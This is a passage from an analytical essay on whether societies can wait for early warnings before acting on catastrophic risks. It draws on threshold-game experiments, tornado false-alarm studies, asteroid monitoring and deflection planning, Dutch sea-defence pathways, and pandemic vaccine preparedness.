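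If Drijfhout and colleagues are right, people could set off the shutdown in their own lifetimes and leave a later generation to experience it, much as in Liski and Salanié's model. The difference is that oceanographers can measure winter mixing, so they might notice that the shutdown had been set off. As of 2026, statistical methods still could not reliably date a collapse. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, say tipping points are extremely difficult to predict by running a model forward from today's conditions, which is why researchers rely on signs of weakening in the observations. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend treating such signs as evidence about the probability of a collapse, not as a forecast that one is imminent.

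Governments can make some decisions on a probability alone. Greenhouse gas levels are slow to bring down, which makes them more like the shoreline in the fishery model than the anglers. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and energy systems take decades to replace, so governments that wait for an unmistakable signal before cutting emissions would probably be too late to save the circulation. They could more reasonably postpone some of the spending on new crops, heating and harbours, since a shutdown that takes decades would leave time for much of that work.

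## Experiments and field studies on whether people act on warnings

A reactive strategy needs both instruments that produce warnings and people who act on them. The evidence on how people respond to warnings comes mainly from laboratory games, tornado records and American elections.

### Games with a hidden threshold

In the laboratory games, players pay into a common fund, and everyone loses heavily if the total falls short of a threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran a version with 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each player €0.05. If the group's total fell below the threshold, each player lost €15. The players first made non-binding proposals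 for a group target and non-binding pledges, and then made a single real contribution.

Some groups knew the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it was somewhere in a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely.

Game theory predicts that behaviour should change sharply once the range passes a certain width. If the range is *R* chips wide and the total is already inside it, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/*R*. That is worth €15/*R* to the player who buys the chip, who pays €0.95 for it after the €0.05 return. Buying expensive chips is therefore in a player's own interest only if

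*R ≤ 15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8.*

When the range is narrower, selfish players will contribute as long as they expect the others to. When it is wider, each player does better by holding back, although everyone would be better off if they all contributed.

| Threshold (chips) | Average group contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
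| 145–155 | 153.5 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 117.4 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 112.9 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 77.2 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

The results fit the prediction well. The six groups in the 145–155 range that were not certain to escape still had a 30% to 80% chance of doing so. Among the 30 groups with wider ranges, only one had any chance of escaping, and that chance was 7%. Players also pledged slightly more as the range widened, but their contributions fell by half, so their promises were least reliable when the threshold was most uncertain.

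In an earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. If that holds outside the laboratory, research into where a threshold lies would help cooperation more than research into the damage from crossing it.

The limit of 15.8 chips depends on the stakes. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the limit would be about 158 chips, and selfish players would have reason to cooperate even with a range of 100 to 200. A government therefore can't use the game to work out how precise a real warning has to be. For a very large catastrophe, the theory gives more reason to expect cooperation than the table does, provided that people weigh the full loss.

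### A warning halfway through

Barrett and Dannenberg's players had the same information throughout. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell tested what happens when a warning arrives after people have started to contribute. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia and put them in groups of six, with ten groups in each of four treatments. Each player received $40 and contributed $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total was below the threshold at the end, each player lost 90% of their remaining money. Before rounds 1 and 6, the players made non-binding proposals and pledges.

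In one treatment, the players knew that the threshold was $120. In the other three, they knew at first only that it was between $0 and $240. Players in one of these three learned nothing more. In the other two, an unexpected warning at the start of round 6 narrowed the range to within either 30% or 10% of $120.

| Treatment | Final range | Average group contribution | Groups that gave $120 or more | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
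|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold | $120 | $119.0 | 90% | 90% |
| No warning | $0–240 | $101.4 | 30% | 42% |
| Wide warning | $84–156 | $109.4 | 40% | 38% |
| Narrow warning | $108–132 | $124.2 | 70% | 61% |

The last column accounts for where the threshold might fall within each range. This makes the groups that had no warning look better than they should, because with a range starting at $0, even a group that gave only $60 had a one in four chance of reaching the threshold.

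The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game (p = 0.002 against no warning), but the wide one did not (p = 0.22). The evidence that the narrow warning prevented catastrophes is weaker. If it had no effect, differences as large as those between 30% and 70%, or between 42% and 61%, would still occur about one time in six. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that ten groups per treatment were too few to detect a modest effect reliably. In the first five rounds, before the warning, the narrow-warning groups also contributed about as much as those that knew the threshold, so luck may explain part of their higher total.

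Even with the narrow warning, only 20% of groups gave the $132 that would have made them safe. A group that gave $120, or $20 per player, had a 50% chance of catastrophe, and each player would leave with about $11 on average. If everyone had given $2 more, each would have left with $18 for certain. Groups gave $124.2 on average, almost exactly the $124.7 that the researchers had predicted from a model of self-interested players. The warning made it worthwhile for each player to contribute more, but players could still be tempted to leave the last few dollars to somebody else.

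Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that a warning may have to narrow the uncertainty to between 30% and 10% of the threshold. Groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's game needed a narrower range. Every group failed when the range was 140 to 160 chips, which is within 7% of the midpoint, and the range that worked, 145 to 155, was within about 3%. The two games had different stakes and rules, so the difference is not surprising.

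The warning came as a surprise, so the experiment could not show whether people take more risks when they expect a warning and don't get one, as they do in Diekert and colleagues' model. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that telling players about the warning system beforehand might make them too optimistic.

### A warning that the danger is closer

Real warnings often show that a threat is worse than expected, rather than only narrowing the range of possible thresholds. In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, the same three researchers recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 25 groups per treatment. Each player had 40 tokens, worth £0.50 apiece. Some groups spent five rounds expecting a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens, and then learned that it was around 150.

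| What the group knew | Groups that gave 150 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150, from the start | 64% |
| 100–200, from the start | 28% |
| 50–150, then a warning of 135–165 | 28% |
| 50–150, then a warning of 145–155 | 36% |

Contributions rose sharply after both warnings. All the groups that received the more precise warning gave at least 100 tokens, the midpoint of the original range, compared with 80% of groups that started with the same range and received no warning. But most groups still fell short of 150. Even among groups that knew the exact figure from the start, more than a third fell short, probably because reaching it meant giving up three-quarters of their tokens.

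The late warning left little room for error. A group can contribute at most 20 tokens per round. If it had given 12 per round for five rounds, roughly what the model predicted, it had to give 90 of the 100 tokens still possible to reach 150. If the warning had come two rounds later, the same group could not have reached 150. Still, the groups that got this late but precise warning did about as well as those that had known from the start only that the threshold was between 100 and 200.

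### Vague warnings, and paying for better ones

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management*, had 90 groups of four harvest a shared resource that would collapse beyond a threshold. Groups that knew a range for the threshold cooperated no better than groups that knew only that one existed. Once the researchers revealed the threshold's exact location, the earlier vagueness did not affect whether groups avoided crossing it. This mildly favors a reactive strategy, because it suggests that years of poor information need not spoil the response to a good warning.

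In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, by Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Groups generally did worse when the threshold was uncertain, and worst when they did not know how likely each possible value was. They coped better with the uncertainty if members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

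Someone has to pay for the monitoring that makes a warning precise. In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) let players acquire private information about the threshold, and the share of successes rose by 12 percentage points. It rose by another 11 points when players could see who had acquired the information, mainly when both had. Seeing that another player is informed apparently makes it safer to rely on them.

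Individual players may still buy too little information. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that knowing the threshold is never worth more to one player than the cost of contributing, because the player can use the knowledge only to decide whether to contribute. Information made groups in the model more successful when it was cheap and less successful when it was expensive. When buyers shared what they learned with their group, cooperation took hold at lower levels of risk. This is an argument for having a government or foundation pay for monitoring and publish the results.

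### Tornado warnings and false alarms

Hanson fears that people who have heard many early alarms will ignore the true one. American tornado warnings are a good test of this, because about 75% of them are false alarms, and people who ignore a true one may die.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). They estimated that, other things being equal, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. They also found that false alarms and lead time had effects of about the same size, and concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more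 tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to issue fewer false alarms.

Other studies disagree about whether false-alarm rates predict how people respond to warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that false-alarm rates did predict people's response, as did family circumstances and whether people had made plans.

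The methods have different weaknesses. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, the outcomes that ultimately matter, but did not observe whether anybody ignored a warning. Areas with more false alarms could also differ in ways their data did not capture. Surveys ask about behaviour directly, but people may misremember or exaggerate how careful they are. False alarms seem likely to have a moderate effect overall, though its size could easily vary between regions.

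Stories from single disasters add little evidence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes a man named Spann, who has "no doubt" that false alarms killed people in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2011. Almost 80% of the warnings there were false, but that is barely above the national average.

Tornado warnings are still useful despite false alarms. In earlier work, Simmons and Sutter found that expected deaths were 45% lower for tornadoes that occurred after the weather service installed better radar. They also found that warnings of up to about 15 minutes reduced casualties, while longer ones were associated with more deaths than no warning, possibly because people who had taken shelter and seen no tornado decided the alarm was false. Extra lead time helps only if people keep believing the warning until the danger arrives.

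### Voters and preparedness

Politicians have an electoral reason to delay spending on preparedness. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American disaster spending with election returns and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. It also estimated that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. A dollar invested at 3% interest takes about 92 years to grow to $15, so for ordinary disasters, saving the money gains little by comparison. However, the $15 is an average for the disasters and programmes in the paper's data, and is weak evidence about the return on spending against a risk with no record of damage.

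The finding also weakens the case for a reactive strategy. When a government spends money after a warning but before the catastrophe, voters have not yet seen any damage, and they never will if the response works. Healy and Malhotra divide spending into relief and preparedness and do not examine this kind separately, but politicians who want votes would seem to gain more by waiting for the disaster than by acting on the warning.

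Election returns cannot show whether voters oppose preparedness or just fail to notice it. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) summarises a later study in which Bechtel and Mannino asked Americans directly. People who had lived through more disasters were no more willing to pay for preparedness than people with little experience of them. The researchers attributed opposition to a lack of information or misconceptions. If they are right, explaining the benefits might change voters' minds, though it is easier to support spending in a survey than to vote for the taxes.

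### Risks that have never occurred

None of this evidence comes from the kind of risk that matters most here. The games isolate the effect of a signal better than any field study can, because the experimenter decides who receives it and when. But the players are mostly students playing for a few dozen euros or dollars of the experimenter's money. Their problem is also unusually easy, because they know how much they will lose, when the game ends, that the warning is true and that everyone else has heard it too. Yudkowsky argued that people would lack this shared certainty about the signs of an approaching AI catastrophe. Nobody knows the odds of an unprecedented catastrophe either, and unknown odds hurt cooperation most in Dannenberg and colleagues' game.

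The games are too pessimistic in another respect, because players cannot compel each other to pay. A government can raise taxes and order an evacuation, so the temptation to leave the cost to others matters most between countries or between independent funders. Even countries can change the incentives, and Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay out. Such a treaty takes time to negotiate, so countries that want to rely on one after a warning would have to agree on it beforehand.

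Field studies involve real stakes, but they cover tornadoes and hurricanes, which are familiar hazards. Someone in Alabama can learn from dozens of warnings, and sheltering takes a few minutes. A government may receive only two or three warnings of a given catastrophe in a century, and each response could cost billions. One false alarm might then reduce trust far more than a false tornado warning does, or people might forget it before the next warning. The tornado data cannot show which is more likely.

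The voter studies may apply better to unprecedented risks. If experiencing disasters does not make people support preparedness, then lack of experience may not be the main reason people don't support preparing for a new risk. But voters can use past storms to judge claims about hurricane defences, while with an unprecedented risk they have to trust the experts.

There is some evidence that fixed dates for action help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game by Milinski and colleagues in which groups had to reach an intermediate target halfway through, as well as a final threshold. Contributions rose as the intermediate deadline approached, and somewhat more groups reached the final threshold. Real institutions mostly lack anything similar for climate tipping points. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Building a Coalition for a Nonlinear Climate* reports that warnings of tipping points currently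 come without the authority to respond, response plans or agreed thresholds for institutions to act.

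## Asteroids, sea defences and epidemics: watching first and responding later

Governments already monitor asteroids, sea level and epidemics, and for each hazard some institution has agreed on signals that should trigger a response. The three hazards differ most in how the warning time compares with the time needed to respond.

| Hazard | Lead time | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid with a known orbit | Years to decades | About 3 to 5 years to build a spacecraft, plus the flight |
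| Asteroid or comet found late | From nothing to about two years | The same |
| Gradual sea-level rise | Decades | Decades for the largest works |
| Collapse of Antarctic glaciers | Unknown | Decades for the largest works |
| New epidemic disease | Days to weeks | 11 months for the first COVID-19 vaccine, with a goal of 100 days |

Waiting is easiest to defend for an asteroid with a known orbit and hardest for a new disease.

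### From a yearly chance to a list of orbits

An undiscovered asteroid adds a small chance of disaster to every year. Once astronomers have tracked it long enough, they can calculate its path for roughly the next century, and they nearly always find it will miss Earth. A survey replaces an average impact rate with a list of objects and dates, though it doesn't make impacts rarer.

Astronomers have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which could do worldwide damage. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) gives 874 known asteroids of this size and an estimated 50 still to find. Above 140 metres, which is large enough to devastate a region, astronomers had found 11,373 and expected to find about 14,000 more. They had therefore found about 45%, compared with the goal of 90% by 2020 set by a 2005 law, according to the NASA Office of Inspector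 General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

Other estimates are slightly lower. In February 2026, NASA's planetary defense officer, Kelly Fast, put the share at about 40% of some 25,000 objects (The Washington Times, 2026). Sky at Night Magazine's *We've now found 40,000 asteroids that could pose a threat to Earth* gives about 30% for asteroids between 100 and 300 metres wide, a range that includes smaller objects and excludes the easiest ones to see.

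Suppose asteroids over 140 metres hit the Earth once every 20,000 years on average, a chance of 0.5% per century. If astronomers find 45% of these asteroids and all of those will miss, the remaining chance is about 0.28%. If they find 90% and all of those will miss, it is 0.05%. Monitoring can therefore remove most of the estimated risk before anyone builds a deflector. If astronomers find an asteroid on course for the Earth, there will often be decades to respond, because it will usually pass by many times before it hits.

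Another reason deflection can wait is that nobody knows which asteroid to deflect. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter June 2026* (2026) reports 41,799 known near-Earth asteroids, including 1,980 on the agency's risk list. Most of the listed objects are very small, and their chances of impact are typically far below 1%, according to the agency's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered*. The right spacecraft depends on the target's orbit, mass and composition, which a government building one today would have to guess.

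Waiting too long after the discovery makes the job harder, though. A push along an asteroid's direction of travel changes the length of its orbit, so the displacement builds up with each lap. As a rough rule, a change in speed of *Δv* shifts the asteroid by about 3*Δv* × *t* after a time *t*. Moving it by one Earth radius, *R*, therefore takes

*Δv ≈ R / (3t).*

That comes to about 7 millimetres per second for a push ten years before impact, and 34 for a push two years before. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, a moonlet about 150 metres wide, and changed its speed by roughly 2.7 millimetres per second. By this rule, deflecting an asteroid of similar mass would take three such hits ten years ahead, or 13 two years ahead. Heavier or faster spacecraft would reduce both numbers.

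### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile first detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) put its width at 40 to 90 metres, enough to cause severe local damage. The possible impact date was 22 December 2032. In late January 2025 the estimated chance of impact passed 1%. According to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026), this made it the first asteroid to rise above level 2 on the ten-point Torino hazard scale since Apophis, a much larger object that caused a brief scare in 2004.

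The estimate peaked on 18 February 2025. ESA put the chance at 2.8%, a record for any asteroid wider than 30 metres, and NASA's highest figure was 3.1%, according to CBS News. One night of observations roughly halved the estimate. By 25 February, ESA's figure had fallen to 0.001%.

When an asteroid is going to miss the Earth, its estimated chance of impact usually rises and then collapses. Astronomers can predict only that the asteroid will be somewhere within a region of uncertainty. The chance of impact is the share of that region, weighted by likelihood, in which the asteroid hits the Earth. As new observations shrink the region, the Earth takes up a larger share of it for as long as it remains inside, so the chance goes up. Popular Science's *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?* explains that the chance drops sharply once the region no longer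 includes the Earth.

The same asteroid's possible collision with the Moon shows the arithmetic. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give the asteroid's predicted position along a line, with a standard error of 23,000 km. Only a band 2,630 km wide meant a lunar impact, and its near edge was 8,500 km from the central estimate. If the central estimate had stayed put while the error shrank, the chance would have changed like this:

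| Standard error | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 23,000 km | 4.2% |
| 11,500 km | 6.3% |
| 5,000 km | 3.2% |
| 3,000 km | 0.2% |

Better data would at first have made the collision look more likely, although the asteroid's path had not changed.

The 3% warning was not a mistake, because if astronomers' estimates are sound, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3% will miss. Whether a reactive strategy is practical depends on the resources each of these false alarms uses, and 2024 YR4 used mainly telescope time. Under the agreed trigger, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a UN-endorsed group of space agencies, is due to start planning possible missions when an asteroid over 50 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years. Planning costs far less than a launch, so the group can afford many false alarms.

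An impact on the Moon took longer to rule out. Ground-based telescopes lost sight of the asteroid after March 2025 and were not expected to see it again until 2028. The James Webb Space Telescope observed it in May 2025, which raised the estimated chance of a lunar impact from 3.8% to 4.3%, according to NASA (2025). An impact could have endangered satellites and astronauts. Webb observed the asteroid again in February 2026, when it was about as faint as an almond would be at the distance of the Moon, according to NASA. De Wit and colleagues calculate that it will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km, and they have ruled out any impact on the Earth for the next 100 years.

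If an asteroid in the same position had still threatened the Earth, astronomers without Webb might not have known until 2028 whether it would hit. That would have left four years, but a spacecraft that can travel alongside an asteroid and study it normally takes five years to build. A government that waited for certainty before building one would have been too late. De Wit and colleagues expect more such cases, because new telescopes will find many small asteroids that soon become too faint to follow from the ground. Better surveys will therefore produce more unresolved warnings unless governments also pay for follow-up.

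### What officials would do with fourteen years' notice

In April 2024, NASA and FEMA, the US disaster agency, held an exercise in which about 95 officials and experts considered how to respond to a hypothetical asteroid with a 72% chance of hitting the Earth on 12 July 2038, just over 14 years away. NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* gives the asteroid's likely width as 100 to 320 metres, with anything from 60 to 800 possible. The area at risk ran from the South Pacific across North America to Saudi Arabia. An impact could affect anywhere from zero to 20 million people, with an average of about 270,000. The Sun's glare would prevent any new observations for seven months.

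The participants considered three options:

| Option | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Wait for new telescope observations in November 2024 | – |
| Build a spacecraft to fly past the asteroid | $200–400 million |
| Build a spacecraft to travel alongside it | $800 million–1 billion |

The craft that travels alongside the asteroid could also try to push it off course, for another $200–300 million. Senior leaders favoured building spacecraft but did not expect permission to start soon, according to NASA's *Quick-Look Report* (2024). Senior American officials predicted that Congress would probably not fund even a reconnaissance mission until the chance of impact reached 100%. One participant wrote, "Congress will tell us to wait." NASA's leaders said they would meanwhile study possible missions and look for existing spacecraft to redirect.

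That caution is hard to justify on cost. With a 72% chance of affecting 270,000 people on average, the expected number affected is about 194,000, so even the most expensive flyby would cost about $2,000 per person. The flyby alone would not protect anyone, but without a spacecraft visit nobody could tell how hard the asteroid needed to be pushed. Participants were told that one impactor might be enough, or that it might take 12.

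Fourteen years also leaves little time to spare. NASA says a flyby spacecraft typically takes three years to build, and one that travels alongside the asteroid takes five. Suppose the latter takes another year to arrive, and engineers then spend five years building deflectors based on its findings and one year flying them there. That takes 12 years, leaving two for the push to take effect. If Congress first waited three years for certainty, there would not be enough time for this sequence. NASA could save time by building the deflectors before the findings came in, but it might build the wrong ones. Many participants began the exercise thinking 14 years was ample and came to doubt it.

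The officials were only predicting what Congress would do, and a real asteroid might frighten legislators more than an imaginary one. But funding constraints have already delayed the main American monitoring project, NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope for finding asteroids. Its planned launch slipped from 2026 to 2028 and its cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General.

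The exercise also showed that American and international rules specify when officials should start considering a mission, but not how to choose one or when each option expires. NASA recommends listing in advance each option's decision deadline and how much money it needs at the start. A legislature that wants to wait could then pay a small sum to keep an option open instead of letting it expire.

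### Late discoveries and comets

The case for postponing deflection depends on astronomers finding the asteroid early. They discovered 2019 OK, which was 60 to 130 metres wide, on the day it passed the Earth, well inside the Moon's orbit. They found 2020 LD, which was 50 to 200 metres wide, only after it had passed. The Inspector General estimates that its impact would have released energy equal to 200 megatons of TNT, enough to level buildings more than 20 km away.

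Ground telescopes cannot search near the Sun, so an asteroid approaching from that direction can arrive unseen. The NEO Surveyor space telescope should help, but NASA was still assembling it in October 2026 (NASA 2026). It will need 10 to 12 years of operation to meet the 90% goal, which would be around 2040 if it launches in 2028. China is also planning a warning system, with spacecraft to watch the Sun's direction (Jones 2026, *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids*).

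Even a few hours' warning can be enough for people to protect themselves from the smallest objects. The 18-metre asteroid that exploded above Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 injured more than 1,000 people, many of them with flying glass, and most could have avoided injury by staying away from windows. ESA runs an automatic system that alerts subscribers to imminent impacts, and in May 2026 it sent its first such alert in almost a year and a half. A few hours' warning would be nearly useless against an asteroid that could flatten a city.

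Long-period comets are harder to catalogue than asteroids. They spend nearly all their time too far away for telescopes to see and may take thousands or millions of years to return, so a survey cannot list them in advance. Astronomers discovered comet Siding Spring in January 2013, and it passed close to Mars 22 months later. If it had been heading for the Earth, a five-year building programme begun on its discovery would have finished more than three years too late. Comets account for only a small share of impacts, but a better catalogue of asteroids does not reduce the risk from them.

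Standby capacity would cover some of these cases. In 2016 Joseph Nuth, a NASA scientist, proposed keeping an interceptor and an observer spacecraft in storage, ready to launch within a year. NASA's exercise report recommends a capability to send reconnaissance craft quickly and a process for redirecting spacecraft that are already flying. It also supports a test flight past an asteroid 50 to 100 metres wide, which an American scientific panel ranked as the most important planetary defence demonstration after NEO Surveyor. According to SpaceNews, officials identified the lack of a rapid-launch capability after the 2022 exercise, in which a simulated asteroid hit North Carolina six months after its discovery. Two years later they had held workshops on the problem but still lacked the capability.

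A stored reconnaissance craft would save years of building, but nobody could be sure that a stored deflector would suit the target. Kinetic impact is the only deflection method demonstrated in space, and NASA has done it once, with DART. Fast made clear in 2026 that no deflector was ready. More test flights while no threat is known would shorten the later response without committing anyone to a particular asteroid.

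### How the Dutch postpone their largest sea defences

Much of the Netherlands is below sea level, and its coastal defences have to withstand floods with a yearly chance of anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to less than 1 in 10,000. After the North Sea flood of 1953, the Dutch took until 1997 to finish the Delta Works, their system of dams and storm surge barriers. Work on that scale takes decades, so the Dutch cannot leave all of it until the sea has risen.

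The Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan for flood protection and fresh water, uses adaptation pathways rather than building now for every sea level that might occur by 2200. Planners work out how much sea-level rise each measure can handle, which measures could follow it, and how long those would take to prepare. They build what they need for the next few decades and monitor conditions to see when the next decision is due. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts* (Hermans, de Winter and colleagues, 2025) describes the signals that the programme monitors, which include how much sand the coast needs, how often the storm surge barriers close, how well the land drains, and changes in population and land use, as well as projections of sea level.

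Several of these signals directly measure the strain on the defences, so they are useful even if nobody can explain the cause. A barrier that closes more and more often is nearing the end of its useful life, whether because of melting ice or a change in storms.

Suppose a barrier will be adequate until the sea has risen by another metre, and a replacement takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 5 mm a year, it will rise by 15 cm in that time, so the trigger for starting work is a rise of 85 cm. The sea will take 170 years to rise that far, so almost nobody would want to pay for the replacement today.

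If ice loss speeds up and the sea begins to rise by 20 mm a year just as it reaches the 85 cm trigger, the last 15 cm takes seven and a half years instead of 30. The country then spends more than 22 years behind an inadequate barrier. At the faster rate, the trigger should have been at 40 cm. Planners therefore need to monitor the rate of rise as well as the level, and to lower the trigger when the rate might jump.

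The collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet could eventually raise the sea by several metres, and an Atlantic circulation shutdown could add almost a metre on the Dutch coast. Some recent modelling suggests that two large Antarctic glaciers, Thwaites and Pine Island, will collapse whatever happens to emissions. The date of their collapse is uncertain, though the speed of the resulting rise seems less so. Haasnoot and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptation to uncertain sea-level rise*, worked out what extreme ice loss would do to the Dutch plan. By 2100 the coast might need up to 20 times as much added sand as today, and the barriers would close increasingly often until they had to stay shut. Each investment would last less time, so the large decisions would come closer together while the forecasts were still poor.

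Scientists may be able to detect the ice loss before it shows up in sea level, for instance by measuring warm water beneath the ice shelves or how fast glaciers are losing mass. Nobody yet knows how much lead time such signs would give, and Hermans and colleagues recommend finding out. Until then, the pathways work well for a gradual rise but may not for a sudden one.

Postponing sea defences still has a cost, because the land they would need must be kept free. If a city builds houses where a future dike or water storage area would go, building the defences later becomes far more expensive or politically impossible. Hermans and colleagues report that Dutch planners study the radical changes needed for several metres of sea-level rise, such as closing off estuaries or rerouting rivers, but that these studies remain separate from present investment decisions. Reserving land now would cost much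 less than building the defences and would still allow them to be built later.

They also found that officials often delay long-term decisions because they expect the uncertainty to shrink. They advise against this because the uncertainty may not shrink in time, and research could even reveal new dangers. The pathways approach avoids this problem only if officials act when a signal appears.

### Vaccine capacity before an epidemic

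Epidemics leave much less time. Scientists in China published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later. That was very fast for a vaccine, but the virus had reached most of the world within about two months. No plausible improvement in monitoring would have given 11 months' notice of the pandemic, so the only way to have a vaccine much sooner was to respond faster.

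In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2023), the economists Glennerster, Snyder and Tan estimate the value of preparing vaccine factories in advance. Their programme would spend $60 billion at the outset on plants and supplies, then $5 billion a year, to provide enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months. Using historical data on the frequency and severity of epidemics, they estimate an expected gain of more than $400 billion after costs.

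The condition for waiting can be used to check that result. At 3% interest, delaying the programme by a year saves $1.8 billion in interest and $5 billion in upkeep. Marani and colleagues (2021) estimated that a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 has about a 2% chance of occurring in any year. Delay is then worthwhile only if the extra capacity would save less than $340 billion in such a pandemic. In early 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected COVID-19 to cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by 2024, so preventing about 2.5% of a loss that size would be enough to justify starting now.

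Both calculations assume that scientists find a vaccine for the factories to make. They found one quickly for COVID-19, partly because they had already studied related coronaviruses, but they still have none for HIV after four decades. Factories can also become obsolete or lose their trained staff if they sit idle between pandemics. These problems make the expected gain less certain, but it exceeds the cost by enough that the programme could fail in many pandemics and still be worth funding.

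Existing capacity is much smaller than in the global programme that Glennerster and colleagues describe. If each person needs two doses, vaccinating 70% of the world takes about 11 billion doses. The European Union's standby plants can make 325 million a year, or about 160 million in six months, which is 1.5% of the total. They would take about two years to supply 70% of the EU's population. The plants are a sensible supplement to commercial production.

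### What a vaccine in 100 days would be worth

CEPI, an international fund for vaccines against epidemic diseases, leads an effort to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Most of the work has to happen beforehand. Researchers develop prototype vaccines for each family of viruses that might cause a pandemic, plan trials and keep factories able to switch products. After the warning, they adapt the closest prototype to the new virus.

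*Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley et al., 2024) used a model of the pandemic to estimate that a vaccine in 100 days would have prevented another 8.3 million deaths, mostly in lower-middle-income countries, if countries had imposed the same restrictions as they did. It valued the years of life saved at $14 trillion. With more manufacturing capacity and stronger health systems as well, the estimate rose to 11 million deaths prevented.

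Dividing 8.3 million lives by the 226 days saved gives an average of about 37,000 lives per day. That shows why response time deserves so much money, though some days would have saved more lives than others. The estimate also assumes that scientists could have produced an effective vaccine in 100 days, which nobody has yet done for a new pandemic virus.

The 100-day effort had a clear goal and a good economic case, but it lost some of its American funding in 2025. In May the US government cancelled funding for Moderna's pandemic influenza vaccine, and in August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA vaccines are especially useful for a fast response because manufacturers can change the genetic sequence while keeping most of the process the same. In December CEPI agreed to put up to $54 million into a late-stage trial of the Moderna vaccine.

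### How many days sequencing can add

Most disease surveillance starts with a doctor noticing an unusual illness or a laboratory testing for a known disease. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it can detect a virus that nobody was looking for. Health agencies could use it on samples from hospital patients, sewage or aircraft waste.

Sharma and colleagues (2023) designed such a network, called Threat Net, for emergency departments serving 30% of the American population. They estimated that it would cost $400 million to $800 million a year. In their model, it had a 95% chance of detecting a new virus like the COVID-19 virus by the time 79 people in the country were infected, ten of whom had gone to an emergency department.

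Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, estimated that routine monitoring of hospital patients would have found the original outbreak in Wuhan only 0.4 weeks (about three days) earlier, at 2,300 cases instead of 3,400. Sewage monitoring would not have found it any sooner, though it would help in smaller communities and with diseases that spread for a long time without symptoms, such as polio. Testing air travellers gave little benefit in most of their scenarios.

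The two studies model different networks and places, so neither gives a general figure for how much warning sequencing adds. If cases double every five days, an outbreak takes about 24 days to grow from 79 infections to 2,300. For a COVID-like virus, sequencing might therefore add a few days to a few weeks of warning. Doctors in Wuhan noticed COVID-19 fairly quickly because it sent many people to hospital with severe pneumonia. Sequencing would probably add more warning for a virus whose early cases look like an ordinary cold, or one that causes no symptoms for months.

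### Why monitoring and standby capacity need each other

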